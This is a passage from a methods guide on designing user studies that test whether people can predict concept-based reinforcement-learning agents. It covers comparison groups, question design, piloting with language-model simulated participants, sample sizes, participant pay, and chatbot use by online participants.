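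Errors of this kind test whether participants read the concept values. To test whether they have learned the rule, the experimenter needs an agent with odd habits in f itself, such as going back for the key even when the door is already open. The experimenter could instead set the task in a world where common sense doesn't help. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, had participants work out which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, with a different alien in each question. A study of the key-and-door agent could replace the key and the door with two unfamiliar objects, but it would then no longer test whether familiar concept names help, which is much of the reason for using concepts.

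### Combinations that can't occur

A concept change can describe an impossible situation, such as setting "door open" to yes when the picture shows the door shut. In a strict bottleneck, the question still has a definite answer because f receives only the concept values, but participants may answer based on the picture. Hiding the picture once the change appears should help, as should a practice question with feedback. In an agent with a residual channel, the image still influences the action after the change, so the experimenter has to run the whole agent with the original image and the changed value together.

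A new value for one concept may also contradict the value of another. Suppose the door starts shut, only the key opens it, and the agent never drops the key. The agent then always holds the key when the door is open, so two of the eight combinations of values never occur. Two of the eight questions use these combinations, because they take away the key while the door is open.

The experimenter could exclude such questions to leave only situations that participants can picture, but this may remove something worth testing. Of the 14 single-concept changes between the six possible combinations, ten alter the action. The other four are all changes to "facing the door", so the remaining questions would never reveal that a participant wrongly believed the key always matters.

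Changing linked concepts together keeps the situation realistic. If the agent loses the key and the door shuts, the correct answer changes from "go to the goal" to "fetch the key", so participants must know which values have changed. They might also answer correctly by considering only the key or only the door, which makes the question a weaker test of either concept.

The longer the list of concepts, the harder it is to change one without changing others. In the DoorKey agent that Ye and colleagues trained, moving the agent by one cell changes a coordinate and may also change which neighbouring cells are free. Automated tests often change concepts in groups too. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, corrects whole groups instead of single concepts. For an agent in a simulated world, the safest way to find out which concepts change together is to edit the world itself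 and record all the resulting concept values.

Some models learn the links from data, like the bird classifier of Singhi and colleagues that updates its other concepts after each correction. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this by treating the scores behind the concept probabilities as jointly normally distributed. When the user sets one concept i, the expected score of another concept j moves by

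shift in j = (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × shift in i

This works well for filling in facts about a bird, but correlated concepts don't necessarily affect each other. During play, the key-and-door agent holds the key whenever the door is open, so the two concepts are correlated. If the experimenter sets "holding the key" to yes, a model with learned links would raise the value of "door open", although picking up a key doesn't open anything. Learned links are appropriate for these questions only if the agent itself uses them. The correct answer then has to include the resulting updates to other concepts, and participants have to know about those updates.

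The remaining option is to keep impossible combinations but test them separately. Hase and Bansal faced a similar choice with movie reviews that a program had edited by swapping words, producing text no real reviewer would have written. They kept these reviews because the model would still respond to them in some way, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. The argument is stronger for agents, because a faulty concept predictor can produce an impossible combination during ordinary play.

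But f may never have received the combination in training, so its action there could be arbitrary. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) offers some related evidence from classifiers given images unlike their training data. Corrections worked much better in a model whose internal concept representations stayed within their usual range. If participants mispredict an agent on an impossible combination, this may well be because f follows no sensible rule there. That is worth reporting about the agent, but such errors are a poor measure of what participants have learned from the display.

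For most studies, the main score should probably come from combinations of concepts that are possible in the environment, with linked concepts changed together only where the environment's rules require it. A few impossible combinations can follow in a separately scored block. Putting them last stops them from confusing participants about the ordinary questions.

### What each comparison group isolates

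A high score alone doesn't show that the concepts helped. Suppose the main group watches the agent play, sees its concept values, and also sees their effects, meaning which single-concept changes would alter the current action and what the new action would be. Each of the following groups lacks something that the main group has:

| Comparison group | What its members study | What a lead for the main group would show |
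|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The rules of the game only | Studying this agent teaches people more than common sense does |
| Behaviour examples only | The agent playing | The concept display adds something to watching |
| Concept values without effects | The agent playing, with its values | Seeing the effects helps, beyond seeing the values |
| Meaningless names | Everything the main group sees, but with the concepts called C1, C2 and C3 | The meanings of the names help |
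| Black-box agent with the same reward | An ordinary agent playing | People can predict this concept-based agent better than an ordinary one that performs equally well |

If a study can include only one comparison group, that group should see only behaviour examples, because people learn a lot just by watching. The groups should also see the same amount of behaviour, which is why Sixt and colleagues showed 50 images in every condition. Study time is harder to equalise, because a fuller display takes longer to read. Hase and Bansal fixed the number of examples and let participants read at their own pace, but acknowledged that one could fix the time instead. Fixing the time seems more informative for people who will use an agent under time pressure.

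The group that sees values without effects is important because many concept-based agents come with only a list of values. An explanation of one decision may also leave out what would happen after a change. In an example from Hase and Bansal, a classifier judged a movie review positive, and the explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The test replaced "bittersweet" and two other words, but the explanation didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet". Similarly, "it opened the door because it had the key and was facing the door" doesn't explain what the agent does when it isn't facing the door.

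Participants who see codes instead of meaningful concept names must also be tested with those codes ("Suppose C3 were yes"), so they are the only group whose test screen has to differ. If they do as well as the main group, people are learning the rule from the pattern of values, and the meaningful names contribute little. If the main group does better, the experimenter should check which questions it does better on. An advantage only where the agent behaves as common sense suggests could mean that the names help people guess, while an advantage on questions about the agent's odd habits is better evidence that the names help people learn.

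The black-box group's results are the hardest to interpret. Two agents with the same reward can behave very differently, and one may be easier to predict because it always takes the same route. Comparing the groups only on states where both agents take the same action reduces this problem, but those may be the easy states. The black-box agent also has no concept values to change, so its group can only answer questions about real changes in the environment, such as someone opening the door, and the main group would have to answer the same questions. Even then, the result would apply only to those two agents, so a claim about concept-based agents in general needs several trained agents of each kind.

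### Changing only the presentation

It's much easier to compare displays when the model behaves identically in every group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses before each one. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices. Four groups had help from a model that added up weighted features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

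The researchers built the two formulas so that their rounded predictions agreed on nearly all the test apartments. Every participant saw the same apartments with all eight feature values. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights, and worst overall. The second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new people, had the same result. Testing only the two-feature formula would have suggested that showing a model's workings helps people predict its output. This is a good reason to test a concept-based agent's display with its full list of concepts, not just a shortened one.

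The weights stayed on the screen during the test, so people with the two-feature formula could calculate the answer. Their success shows that a short formula is easy to apply, but not necessarily that they remembered it. An agent study can make the same kind of comparison by showing every group the same concept-based agent and varying only the display. The groups in the table that watch the same agent play are set up this way.

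The experiments also measured whether people noticed a model's mistakes, separately from whether they could predict its output. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formulas priced them too high. For the more unusual one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who had seen the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who hadn't. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout removed this difference, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. So someone who can predict that an agent will walk towards the goal may still not notice that the door in its way is shut. A study that makes claims about supervision needs to ask participants directly whether the agent's next move is a mistake.

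Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always put the unusual apartments last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. States where an agent makes an obvious mistake could have the same effect, but these states can't all go at the end if they are meant to stop participants from always predicting the best move. Withholding the correct answers until the end of the test is a reasonable compromise.

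### How complicated the display can be

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make a rule hard to use. Participants saw a list of if-then rules describing, for example, what food an alien wants when it is laughing or on the weekend. Three of the six experiments were about recipes and three were about medicines. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or said whether replacing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right.

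The table gives the average extra time for a correct answer, in seconds:

| Change to the question | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asking about a replaced fact instead of a prediction | 8.6 to 21.0 | 13.7 to 19.9 |

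The intermediate concepts are the most relevant to concept-based agents. Each was a combination of facts that the rules used more than once. People worked faster when the combination was written out in full inside the rules than when it had a name and a separate definition, by 13.0 seconds for medicines and 7.9 seconds for recipes. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The names were unfamiliar, so participants had to look up each definition. People don't need to look up "holding the key", but they might need to look up a concept like "opponent in range", and adding it to the display could slow them down even if it shortens the rule.

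None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. An agent study that gives similar instructions and records only accuracy could miss the extra time people need to understand a complicated display.

People answered questions about a replaced fact more slowly and less accurately than prediction questions, even though the replaced-fact questions had only two possible answers and guessing would often have been right. Lage and colleagues still suggest that future studies could use prediction questions alone, because the same kinds of complexity slowed people down on both. That may be fair for their task, where the complete rules were on the screen and both kinds of question required participants to apply them.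 It's less convincing when participants have to learn an agent's rule, because they can then answer the prediction questions from habit and common sense.

The results also come from a selected group, because only 367 of the 900 people recruited answered enough practice questions correctly to stay in the analysis. Excluding people who haven't understood the task is reasonable, but an agent study should do it before assigning people to groups. If the practice questions use each group's own display, more people will be excluded when the display is confusing, and the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is.

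### Before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal measured the same people before and after they saw explanations. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's answers for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
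4. They predicted the answers for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, which had no separate study steps, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's answer and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's answer for the edited version. They then repeated the task with explanations of the model's answers to the original inputs.

The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 answers about two kinds of classifier. One judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Before the explanations, they were right 69.7% of the time in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The table gives the change afterwards, in percentage points:

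| Explanation | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most influential features (LIME) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A rule that covers the case (Anchor) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| A similar known case (Prototype) | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that would change the answer (Decision Boundary) | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.032), and the margins of error were around 8 to 12 points. When the researchers grouped the same answers by type of data instead, LIME improved predictions about income by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and about one would be expected by chance alone, so the evidence for any one method is weak. Still, the table shows why a study shouldn't assume that forward and counterfactual questions will favour the same explanation.

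The protocol is still in use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows the protocol's two-phase forward test to study language models' explanations of their own answers, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual prediction to compare two types of explanation.

Practice could account for some of the improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute entirely to the explanations, because nobody repeated the test without them. The forward scores barely rose on average, which suggests that practice didn't help much there, but all five counterfactual scores rose, by about 6 points on average. A group that goes through both rounds without explanations would show how much scores rise from practice alone.

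### The same people or different people

In a within-person design, each participant works under more than one condition. People differ a lot in how well they make predictions, and comparing each person's results across conditions removes most of this variation. In a between-person design, each participant works under only one condition. This requires more participants but prevents experience with one condition from affecting results in another.

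That risk is serious for displays of the same agent, since participants can't forget what a concept display has taught them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran into this problem in a pilot for their third experiment. For each apartment in turn, people estimated the price, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate. Their first estimates should have been the same in every group, but people who had seen the two-feature formula with its weights gave first estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had started using its weights themselves. In the final version, the researchers collected first estimates for all 12 apartments before mentioning a model.

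Lage and colleagues varied the type of question and the level of complexity within each person, and assigned different people to recipes and medicines. A similar mixture would suit an agent study. Every participant can answer both next-action and concept-change questions, while different groups see different displays. The groups that study the same agent could follow this order:

1. Everyone watches the agent play without concepts and answers some next-action questions.
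2. Each group studies the same episodes again with its own display. The behaviour-only group simply watches them again.
3. Everyone answers next-action questions about new states.
4. Everyone answers the concept-change questions, with the impossible combinations last.

The first set of answers shows how well each person did before the displays differed, so the analysis can adjust for it. The behaviour-only group shows how much people improve from practice and a second viewing. Using two question sets of similar difficulty, and swapping their order for half of the participants, prevents people from relying on memory of their earlier answers. The first step shouldn't include concept-change questions, because they would introduce the concepts to the group that isn't meant to see them.

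Participants also have to remember what they studied, and some in Hase and Bansal's study found it hard to retain what they had learned from 16 examples. If the agent's future users will have its concept display in front of them, participants could answer an additional block of questions with the display in view. Comparing their scores with and without it would show whether they had learned the agent's rule or still needed to look it up.

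## Trying the study on language models first

Before recruiting anyone, an experimenter can try the draft study on a language model that answers in place of a person. This simulated participant gets the same instructions, explanation of the agent and example decisions as a person would. It then predicts what the agent will do in new cases, and a program scores its predictions. The experimenter uses it deliberately, unlike the chatbots that some online participants secretly use. Such a trial can help improve the questions, but whether it can show which explanation would help people most is much less certain.

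### ConSim

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used simulated participants to compare ways of extracting concepts from trained text classifiers in *ConSim* (2025). One classifier, for example, reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. Each test has up to three phases:

1. Initial phase. The simulated participant reads a description of the task and usually a general explanation of which concepts matter for each class.
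2. Learning phase. It studies 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Some conditions skip this phase.
3. Evaluation phase. It predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations of these texts.

The score is the share of new texts where the prediction matches the classifier's answer. The classifier misclassified half of the selected texts, so always naming the true class would score only about 50%.

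Poché and colleagues ran more than 24,000 of these tests with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. When the classes had their real names, concept explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts without using the concepts. The explanations clearly helped when names such as "surgeon" were replaced with codes such as "Class_0". Non-negative matrix factorization ranked first overall among the extraction methods, and two others ranked below giving no explanation.

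The ranking barely changed when two Gemini models replaced GPT-4o-mini. But the researchers never compared it with a ranking from people, and they acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" the two would be similar. They rely on earlier evidence from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), in which seven language models repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how well they matched people varied with the model and with settings such as its memory.

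People might well rank ConSim's explanations differently than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini predicted better when explanations described a concept by the five words that activated it most than when they used a label proposed by another language model. One of these word lists was "faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london", which would probably tell a person very little.

### Simulation generality and precision

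In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied the explanations that language models give for their own answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite answer.

The researchers score an explanation on changed questions, using only those for which the explanation implies an answer:

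precision = share of these questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these questions

Suppose the key-and-door agent goes to fetch the key whenever it doesn't have it, even when the door is open. The questions are the eight combinations of values for the three concepts, and the similarity of two combinations is the fraction of the three values that match.

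The explanation "it goes to the goal whenever the door is open" implies an answer for four combinations. The agent goes to the goal in only two of them, so precision is 50%. Of the six possible pairs of these combinations, four match on two of the three values and two match on one. The average similarity is (4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 6 = 0.56, so generality is 0.44.

The explanation "it goes to the goal whenever the door is open and it holds the key" covers only two combinations. It is right about both, so its precision rises to 100%, but its generality falls to 0.33.

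Both scores leave out questions that the explanation doesn't settle, so an explanation isn't penalised for them. In one of Chen and colleagues' two tasks, this removed more than 40% of the generated questions. Participants in a study of an agent have to answer such questions too, so these questions should count towards the results.

To save human effort, the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could work out the implied answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On yes/no questions about general knowledge, kappa was 0.504 between two people and 0.486 between GPT-4 and a person. On the second task, choosing the better of two replies, the values were 0.265 and 0.296, respectively.

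This is encouraging, but the task was to decide what an explanation logically implies, under instructions designed to make people's judgements more alike. GPT-4 could make those decisions as people do but learn an agent's rule from examples quite differently. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the two scores to longer texts, where the judges checked whether particular pieces of information appeared. On news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.61, against 0.54 between people), but on medical advice it agreed with them less well (0.65, against 0.74).

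As one check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. It is worth running a similar check on simulated participants by showing them a misleading explanation of the agent. If their scores don't fall, they aren't using the explanation.

### People and language models on the same questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gives the most direct comparison of people and language models. In the study, 28 people and two language models predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers before and after seeing its explanations. People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, although their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

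The language models' scores rose far more than people's, but the models could answer that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong, while people had to choose an answer. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the stronger model, GPT-4.1, gained 16 points on average, mostly because it answered 81% of the questions instead of 64%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 2 points, similar to the rise in people's accuracy. (Figures for some other conditions can't be right, because they show more questions answered correctly than answered at all.) A fair comparison has to give people and language models the same options.

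GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 57%. Agreement also depended heavily on the type of question. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's predictions on 82% of questions that added background facts but only 30% of those that changed a premise, for example by asking about Mount Fuji if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. Changed premises are the closest equivalent to a concept change. People correctly predicted only 36% to 40% of GPT-4's answers to these questions, below the 50% expected from guessing.

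People and GPT-4.1 also differed in where explanations helped. People gained most on questions with added background facts (6 points), while GPT-4.1, given step-by-step explanations, gained least on these (1 point), having already scored 82%. However, people gave only 100 answers before and 100 after, so 6 points is a difference of six answers, and data this noisy can't show whether a simulation ranks anything correctly.

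*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used GPT-5-mini instead of human participants to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. The share of answers it predicted exactly rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it saw a model's step-by-step reasoning on another question about the same passage, but by only 3 to 4 points when it saw a justification written after the answer.

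But reasoning from a different model helped too. Reasoning from a Llama model added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted that model, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the others. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, not about the model that wrote the reasoning. A study of an agent can include the same control by giving some participants an explanation of a different agent in the same environment. If that helps them nearly as much, participants are mostly learning about the environment rather than the agent.

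*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that models' explanations of themselves helped other language models predict them better, by 4 to 11 points. The conclusion held with a different set of predictors, so it is less likely to depend on one model's quirks. But all the predictors could still differ from people in the same way.

### Predicting reinforcement-learning agents

There is less work on agents that act over time. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models a record of an agent's recent states, actions and rewards, and asked them to predict the agent's next action. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the models beat the one-in-three accuracy of random guessing. They did worse on tasks with more complicated states and actions. Longer records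 generally helped, but sometimes made predictions worse.

The answer format also mattered. In a pendulum-balancing task, the smaller Llama model was right at most 11% of the time when it had to give the range the action fell in, but up to 48% of the time when it gave the number itself. Many people would probably find giving the range easier.

These language models are long outdated, and the agents had no named concepts, but the study still shows how easily a scorer can grade predictions against the wrong answers. When the language models judged whether a proposed action was the agent's next one, a human reviewer sometimes marked the agent's real action as wrong because it was illogical. GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the reviewer and 67% against what the agent actually did, which is the right measure for a study of prediction.

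### What a pilot can find

A pilot with simulated participants is most useful when the experimenter runs the same questions several times and changes what the participants see:

| What the simulated participant gets | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The question without any study material | It is usually right | Common sense or knowledge of the game is enough |
| The explanation and answer options, but not the state or the change | It is usually right | The explanation gives the answer away |
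| The agent's complete rule | It is usually wrong | The wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong |
| The normal study material, with the question reworded or the options reordered | Its answer changes | The question depends on details that shouldn't matter |
| The normal study material | Every run is right, or every run is wrong | The question may not distinguish between explanations |

The last two warnings are weaker than the others. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers also depend on the persona assigned to the model and on the response format. An unstable answer may therefore reflect a weakness in the model rather than in the question. A question that the model answers correctly in every run may still be hard for people, so the experimenter should try it on a few people before dropping it.

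Reading the model's reasoning can help find the cause. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that simulates 50 participants with different biographies and uses their reasoning to check whether they understand a question as its author intended. If the simulated participants disagree about what "facing the door" means, for example, a clearer definition would probably help people too.

### What a pilot cannot find

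A language model may already know the best strategy for a familiar game, so it can predict what a well-trained agent will do without learning anything from the explanation. Every display then looks equally good. Replacing familiar names with codes reduces this problem, as it did in ConSim. But a study of concepts usually needs to test whether their names help people, which a pilot with codes can't do.

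Language models also don't get bored or tired reading a long list of concepts, so a pilot would miss the slowdown that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in people. In the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted worst when they were shown all eight weights. A language model could use those weights to compute the weighted sum and might predict best, which would reverse the ranking. It could also apply the parity agent's rule, once told it, about as easily as the copying agent's.

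Simulated participants may not share people's misconceptions either. A person might assume that the agent always needs the key, or forget halfway through that the question is about what the agent registers. *UnexpectedParrots* mentions earlier simulations with a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning that their answers were more accurate than people's. Telling the model to act like a tired or careless person will change its answers, but not necessarily in the way that tiredness changes a person's. In a test with 30 people, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating them accurately.

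Running the model more times doesn't solve these problems. A thousand runs give a precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, but they aren't a sample of a thousand people. A statistically significant difference between two displays therefore shows only that the model responds to them differently.

### When to rely on a simulated ranking

A simulation can get people's scores wrong and still put explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which this is guaranteed for two explanations, A and B:

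|error_A − error_B| < |human_A − human_B|

Here human_A is people's average score with explanation A, and error_A is the simulated average minus that score. Suppose people score 70% with A and 60% with B, while simulated participants score 90% and 85%. The errors, 20 and 25 points, differ by less than the 10-point gap between people's scores, so A still comes first in the simulation. If the simulated scores were 85% and 88%, the errors would differ by 13 points, and B would wrongly come first.

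Kenny and colleagues had 14 language models repeat five human studies. One compared three ways of teaching people about blood alcohol, and the human groups scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%. With gaps this small, a model can get the order wrong if its errors for two groups differ by 3 points. Another study compared three dashboards for improving a classifier, and 12 of the 14 models' rankings correlated positively with people's. But a random order of three items does so half the time, and only five models had confidence intervals entirely above zero. The intervals also don't account for error in the human ranking, which came from a limited sample.

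Relying on a simulated ranking is justified only if switching from one explanation to another affects the language model's scores in the same way as people's scores. High agreement on individual answers isn't enough to show this. If a person and a language model are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, they will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²).

A reasonable rule is to rely on simulation for ranking explanations only when all of these conditions hold:

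- People and simulated participants have both done the planned task, such as predicting actions after concept changes, with at least five pairs of explanations. Each pair should come from a different agent, and the experimenter should fix the language model, prompt and scoring beforehand.
- The human results clearly favour one explanation in every pair.
- The simulation favours the same explanation in all five pairs. Random guessing would achieve this about 3% of the time (1/32). If the simulation gets one pair wrong, it should get at least seven others right, which gives a similar chance (9/256).
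- The new explanations and agents are similar to the tested ones, and the simulated lead is larger than the largest difference in errors found in the test.

The last condition applies Kenny and colleagues' reasoning to a case where nobody knows the human scores yet. If the simulated and human gaps differed by up to 12 points in the test, a simulated lead of 5 points could easily disappear or reverse with people, while a lead of 20 points would probably hold.

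None of the comparisons described here meets this rule for concept-based agents. Meeting it would require at least five separate comparisons with people, which is worthwhile only for a group that plans to rank many explanations. A group with two or three explanations to compare should use the simulation to fix the questions and then recruit people.

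## Setting the sample size and analysing the answers

Interpretability is defined here relative to a group of people, so the choice of participants determines which people a study's conclusions apply to. A study with more participants can detect smaller differences.

### Who should take part

| Participants | What good predictions would support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | People without special knowledge can learn to predict this agent from this display | They may know too little about the task to make sense of some concepts |
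| Experienced players | People who know the game can predict the agent | They can often guess the agent's move from knowing good play |
| Domain experts | The people who would supervise the agent can predict it | Few are available, and their time is expensive |

Lay people are the natural participants for testing an agent meant for the public. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, tried to identify why an agent had failed. Recruiting whoever is easiest to reach can produce a more specialised sample than the researchers wanted. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) recruited 41 people through university emails and social media and kept 38 after quality checks. On average, these 38 rated their familiarity with video games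 at 8.1 out of 10, which the researchers say may have affected how useful the explanations were. We can learn little from such a group about people who have never played.

Lay people can't replace experts in these tests, because experts won't necessarily do better. Experts have stronger expectations about what an agent should do, and those expectations may lead them to the wrong prediction if the agent uses its concepts differently.

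### Exploring first, then confirming

Experimenters rarely know in advance how people will misread an agent. A few interviews can reveal this, but any hypothesis they suggest must be tested on different people. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two studies of how people understand a reinforcement learning agent while it is still learning.

In the first, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers sorted the comments into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. They also found problems with the method. People who saw short clips made about three times as many comments as people who saw full-length videos. The researchers had also asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people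 to describe it as human.

For the second study, the researchers used short clips, replaced the agent's elf-like figure with a cone-shaped robot, and added a robot arm that pushes a box of medication. They tried the materials on four people and then preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting data. They recruited 35 new people through Prolific and excluded one for inattentive answers. After each of six clips, the other 34 answered one open question about each of the four themes, giving 816 answers. On average, participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage of learning.

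The questionnaire named the four themes and included no irrelevant theme for comparison, which weakens this confirmation. People asked what goals a robot has will probably mention goals. The researchers also used the second set of answers to divide the themes into 16 narrower groups, so that part of the study was exploratory. Neither study scored whether people could predict what the agent would do.

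The interviews do suggest a belief to test for with concept-based agents, because some people thought the agent had memorised which squares were dangerous. The key-and-door agent has no memory, because f depends only on the current concept values. Someone who assumes that it remembers an earlier attempt to open the door may mispredict its next action. An experimenter could ask a few people to think aloud while they answer draft questions, and then write new questions to test for any such beliefs. The main study should use new participants, and its preregistration should state the main comparison, the sample size, the exclusions and the analysis.

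### Training, exclusions and pay

Training should teach participants the task but not the agent's rule. They need to know what each concept means, that they should predict the agent's action even if it is a mistake, and that changing a concept changes what the agent registers, not the room itself. Practice questions about a different agent can test all three before the experimenter assigns groups. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), Prolific requires researchers to give people a second chance at such questions.

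Excluding people because of what they do after assignment can bias the comparison. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared two ways of explaining plans, and kept only people who finished the study, made some progress on the task and used the explanation interface at least once. Like practice questions based on each group's own display, this rule can make a confusing interface look better than it is. The experimenter can avoid the problem by analysing everyone assigned, then repeat the analysis with the exclusions to see whether they matter. If the experimenter expects to lose 10% of participants for other reasons, they need to recruit 58 people for a group of 52.

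Pay also affects how carefully people answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Only 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus, and most researchers did not explain how they set the amount. When participants are asked to predict an agent's actions, researchers should pay the bonus for correct predictions. Paying for good moves, or for winning the game, would encourage participants to say what the agent ought to do instead of what they expect it to do.

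The base payment should be fair even for someone who learns nothing from the display. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), everyone received $5.60, including people who were later excluded, plus $1.60 based on accuracy. The researchers in the world-models study promised $0.50 for high-quality responses but then gave it to everyone. The promise may still have motivated people who didn't know everyone would get the money.

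### Chatbots and automated answers

A bonus for accuracy also gives participants a reason to ask a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on how often they do so. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the workers' records of 712,930 completed studies. ChatGPT had helped with about 1% of these submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted ones. The estimate could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because most also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

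Studies that look for signs of chatbot use in particular tasks find more of it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves, based on keystroke data. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants (only four people) in a short Prolific survey, but 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform for paid online tasks.

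Fully automated participants are a separate problem, and the evidence on them conflicts. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and puts automated answers at 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific paid for the study and that outsiders can't test its detection tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of these failures may come from inattentive people, who are probably more common online than in a laboratory. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* shows that automation is possible, with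 bots that completed three typical behavioural experiments using prompts alone.

Participants in a study of agents can use chatbots even if the questions are multiple choice. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's chatbot detector checks only open-ended questions. Comprehension checks may not help much either. Suspected chatbot users did worse than others on Xu and Malkin's check (67.4% correct against 90.9%), but those in the keystroke study outperformed everyone else, by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

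Suppose 9% of people in every group use a chatbot that scores equally well whatever the display. A 10-point difference between displays then shrinks to 9.1 points, and detecting it takes about 21% more people. In the keystroke study's simulations, the increase was similar, at up to 30%. Uneven use is worse because it can raise one group's average without anyone having learned anything. If 10% of the concept group use a chatbot that scores 95%, and nobody in the comparison group does, the concept group's average rises from 60% to 63.5%. Such uneven use could easily happen if the concept display is tiring to read.

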